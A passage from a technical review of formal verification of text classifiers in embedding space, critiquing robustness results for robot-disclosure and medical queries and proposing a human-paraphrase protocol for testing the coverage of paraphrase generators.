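In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues added rewrites by the language model Vicuna, which come closer to real rewordings. They report that verified boxes contained up to 21.65% of the altered robot questions and 70.6% of the altered medical queries. However, they appear to have tested the boxes on the same sentences they used to build them. The robot test has 44,013 sentences, exactly the number of alterations they generated for the boxes (14,450 with typing errors, 17,340 with word changes and 12,223 rewrites),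 and the medical totals also match exactly.

If so, nearly every test sentence lies in its own box by construction, and the result mainly shows how many boxes the verifier could verify. This explanation is consistent with Marabou verifying 21.89% of the robot boxes and 73.47% of the medical ones. The 70.6% therefore shouldn't be read as coverage of unseen rewordings.

The 2026 verification competition still includes a benchmark built by this method. Ladner and colleagues say its boxes enclose changes to characters and words in 30 dimensions. As with the sheared-digit benchmark, a score on this benchmark is not evidence about real variations.

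### Do the alterations keep their meaning?

Two annotators checked 290 pairs for Casadio and colleagues. One of their tasks was to decide whether the altered sentence still deserved the original's label. The shares they accepted were:

| Altered sentences | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, typing errors and word changes | 88% | 85% |
| Robot questions, Vicuna rewrites | 78% | 70% |
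| Medical queries, typing errors and word changes | 90% | 98% |
| Medical queries, Vicuna rewrites | 88% | 74% |

The rewrites are the closest here to real rewordings but also the least reliable. Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" and "Where did my period go??" into a request for help finding something misplaced.

The annotators often disagreed about which pairs were wrong, and their agreement on labels was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is partly because it isn't obvious which questions require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. Both annotators thought that one rewrite of a question about computers with feelings was close in meaning to the original but that the original's label no longer applied.

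Casadio and colleagues also tried an automatic filter, which discards an altered sentence if its cosine similarity to the original is 0.6 or less. For the robot questions, the filter with their smallest encoder discarded 33% of the Vicuna rewrites but under 1% of the word changes. A sixth of the word changes should be negations, so the filter must have kept at least 95% of those. It may well have removed some bad rewrites, but it is a poor way to choose test pairs because it discards wordings far from the original and keeps sentences that reverse its meaning.

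### Do the boxes contain the wrong sentences?

The paper's embedding-error test is a partial version of the mismatched-pair control described earlier. Casadio and colleagues took sentences that should not have the label, altered them in the same ways, and checked whether any fell inside a verified box. For medical queries, none of 12,709 did. For robot questions, the worst result was 101 of 40,270, or 0.25%. The sentences that fell inside a box included "You a chump", an alteration of "Are you a chump?"

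They also report that at most 0.09% of boxes contained such a sentence. This is 3 out of 3,400, a total that includes boxes that failed verification and so could not count as errors. Only about 744 boxes passed, so the rate among verified boxes is about 0.4%. For the classifier with ordinary training, the rate is one in about 87, or 1.1%. These rates are still low, but the test sentences came from the collection's existing negative examples. A control with a near miss written for each question would be harder to pass.

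Kezins and colleagues enclosed harmful prompts in boxes and found a trade-off between containing those prompts and excluding others. A single box included too much. Splitting the prompts into clusters and drawing a tight box around each gave a precision near 100% for one model, BERT, but these boxes contained fewer of the harmful prompts than the single box.

Their verifier also found a misclassified point in every configuration of boxes for all three classifiers they tested. They conclude that none of the classifiers provides a strict guarantee over the harmful region. This is correct for the region of vectors, but the misclassified points may not correspond to any prompt someone could type, because of the embedding gap.

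### Do generated sets contain what people write?

For the generator test, the best evidence comes from translation research, where different people's translations of the same sentence serve as independent rewordings. Dreyer and Marcu had annotators build networks of equivalent wordings for 204 sentences averaging 24 words. The annotators' combined networks contained a median of 21 billion wordings per sentence for Arabic originals and 26 billion for Chinese ones.

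Even these networks did not contain every translation that other people had written independently. The average distance from a human translation to the nearest wording in the network was 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. In a 24-word sentence, that is about five word edits for Arabic and eight for Chinese. About half of the edits were minor, such as an optional "the", "this" instead of "that", or a different spelling of a name.

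The number of wordings in a set is a poor guide to its coverage. Adding a third annotator changed these distances by no more than 1%, although combining annotators greatly increases the number of wordings. One more place with a choice of three words triples that number, but if every wording starts with "The approval rate", the set still lacks a sentence that starts with "Hardly anyone approved".

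Distance from the networks did at least separate good translations from worse ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, human translations of a subset of 82 sentences per language averaged 18 for Arabic and 28 for Chinese, while machine translations, which contained more errors, averaged 35 and 52. Three readers also judged the closest wordings in the networks, and at least one of them accepted 90% as grammatical.

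People built those networks by hand. In *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used trained paraphrase generators instead. They tested whether adding paraphrases to a reference translation would cover more of the wording that translation systems produce, as measured by BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that two texts share.

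On 500 sentences, adding five randomly sampled machine paraphrases gave an average BLEU of 47.0, and adding five human paraphrases gave 48.9. The human paraphrases were twice as varied in their vocabulary, but this added little overlap. With machine paraphrases on a larger test, the phrases most often missing still included ordinary ones such as "according to the".

More overlap isn't always better, because the added references can also match bad translations, which is the same problem as over-inclusion in a perturbation set. Using the human paraphrases to compare pairs of translations, Bawden and colleagues corrected 8.30% of the original score's decisions but changed another 6.46% from right to wrong.

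Their data would support a direct coverage test, since they include five human paraphrases for each of 500 sentences, or 2,500 pairs. In one printed example, a machine paraphrased "Now they have come to an agreement" as "They've reached an agreement", and a person wrote "They have reached an agreement". Exact match would count this as a miss because of the contraction. In another example, a longer sentence about an actress's behaviour, none of the twelve machine paraphrases is that close to a human one.

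Recent comparisons of machine and human wording mostly don't measure coverage. According to the thesis *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), people recognised GPT-3's paraphrases with an average accuracy of 53%, barely above chance. As with images, realistic samples don't establish coverage. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had three language models polish human-written texts and studied how the texts' properties changed. It compared each text with the models' rewrites of it, not with another person's rewording.

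*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of coverage. It argues that paraphrases from a freely prompted language model are distributed differently from real users' wording, so some users may be underrepresented. Its solution is to prompt for specific kinds of rewording, such as synonyms, formal style or African American English. A difference between distributions doesn't show which human wordings are missing, but it is a good reason not to use a language model as the only source of test pairs.

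There appears to be no published test of how well a paraphrase generator's latent ball covers held-out pairs. The experiments described earlier found latent vectors for given texts, but they did not limit the radius, and the texts were not rewordings of an input. There is therefore no coverage figure for such a ball comparable even to the approximation errors for photographs.

### A protocol for testing a paraphrase generator

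A workable test could start with 200 input sentences that the generator has not seen. Ten people would reword each one without seeing each other's answers, which gives 2,000 pairs. If measured coverage is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points when the pairs are independent, and about 5.5 points in the worst case, where the ten rewordings of each sentence are either all covered or all missed. At one or two minutes per rewording, the writing would take 33 to 67 hours, whereas Dreyer and Marcu needed 4 to 7.5 hours for a single sentence.

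The instructions should lead writers to produce wordings that people would really use. The two writers who worked for Bawden and colleagues saw each other's paraphrases and tried to make them as different as possible. This approach is useful for finding gaps but not for estimating how common those gaps are. For the robot questions, some writers could be shown only a situation, such as suspecting that a helpline is automated, so that they don't borrow words from the input. The rewordings should also be new, because a language model may have been trained on public collections.

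Three annotators would then check every pair. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is a good model for this step. Its annotators saw pairs of reworded grading instructions and decided only whether both required the same task. For the robot questions, the annotators would need a written rule about which questions require disclosure. Pairs they still disagree on could form a separate group.

Annotators and generators both need a sentence's context. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the language model GPT-5.6-Sol received only the beginning of a survey question and misinterpreted it, so none of its five rewrites worked with the original answer options. The remedy was to include those options in the prompt.

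For each accepted pair, the tester would search the latent ball from several starting points, decode the best vectors and look for an exact match. The tester could also report a second figure that disregards differences in capital letters, punctuation and contractions, provided these exceptions are fixed in advance.

The result also needs a baseline, such as a list of 1,000 rewordings of each input from an ordinary language model. If the list covers as many of the human rewordings as the latent ball does, the ball has no advantage in coverage. The list might even be preferable, because running the classifier on all 1,000 sentences checks the whole set without a verifier.

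For each input, the tester would also search in the same way for two or more mismatched controls. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists useful ways to change a meaning: negation, a different person or thing, a different quantity, and swapped roles. For "The nurse called the doctor", the controls could be "The doctor called the nurse" and "The nurse didn't call the doctor".

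The same pairs and controls can test boxes in embedding space. Here the tester would report how many rewordings fall in their own input's box, in any box, and in any verified box. Before building boxes, one can calculate the gap that *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* defines for each sentence x:

Δ² = min ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² over edits that change the meaning − max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² over edits that keep it,

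where E is the encoder. If the gap is positive, some ball around E(x) contains all the listed rewordings and none of the listed changes of meaning. If it is zero or negative, no ball centred on E(x) can separate them, though a box or another shape still might. Either way, the calculation applies only to the edits on the list.

Studies should report coverage for each kind of rewording, using a radius calibrated for that kind on other input sentences. The kinds that Chataigner and colleagues use are a reasonable start, and typing errors and indirect questions could be added. People should also check the kinds, because when Chataigner and colleagues filtered machine paraphrases automatically, annotators agreed with 93% of the accepted changes to formal style but only 43% of the accepted changes between active and passive voice.

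Some kinds will be rare among the 2,000 pairs. If only 100 pairs are in dialect, a coverage figure of 80% for dialect has a margin of about 8 points even when the pairs are independent. Collecting 300 more dialect pairs would halve that margin. The extra pairs should count only towards the dialect figure, because including them in the overall figure would give dialect more weight than it has among the original rewordings.
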